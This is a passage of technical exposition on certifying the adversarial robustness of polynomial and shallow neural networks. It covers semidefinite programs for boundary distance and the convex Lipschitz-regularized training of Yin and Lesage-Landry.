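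Polynomial networks are easier to certify. Kuelbs and colleagues use another semidefinite program to compute the exact Euclidean distance from any correctly classified input to the decision boundary. Finding the nearest point where the signed score is zero or negative is again a problem with one quadratic constraint. In the example $f(x) = 1 + x - x^2$, the boundary point nearest to 0 is about $-0.618$, so the input 0 is robust for every radius below 0.618.

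A limit on the network's sensitivity also applies at test points. *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks* penalizes sensitivity in a nonconvex training problem. Yin and Lesage-Landry solve a convex restriction of this problem, which can start from an already trained network. The solution's objective is guaranteed to be no worse than that network's. The program of Bai and colleagues has no such guarantee. In the two-point example, it would replace a network whose objective is 0.575 with one whose objective is 1. In regression tests under attack, Yin and Lesage-Landry achieved lower objective values than existing methods, and on some datasets their networks were both more accurate and more robust.
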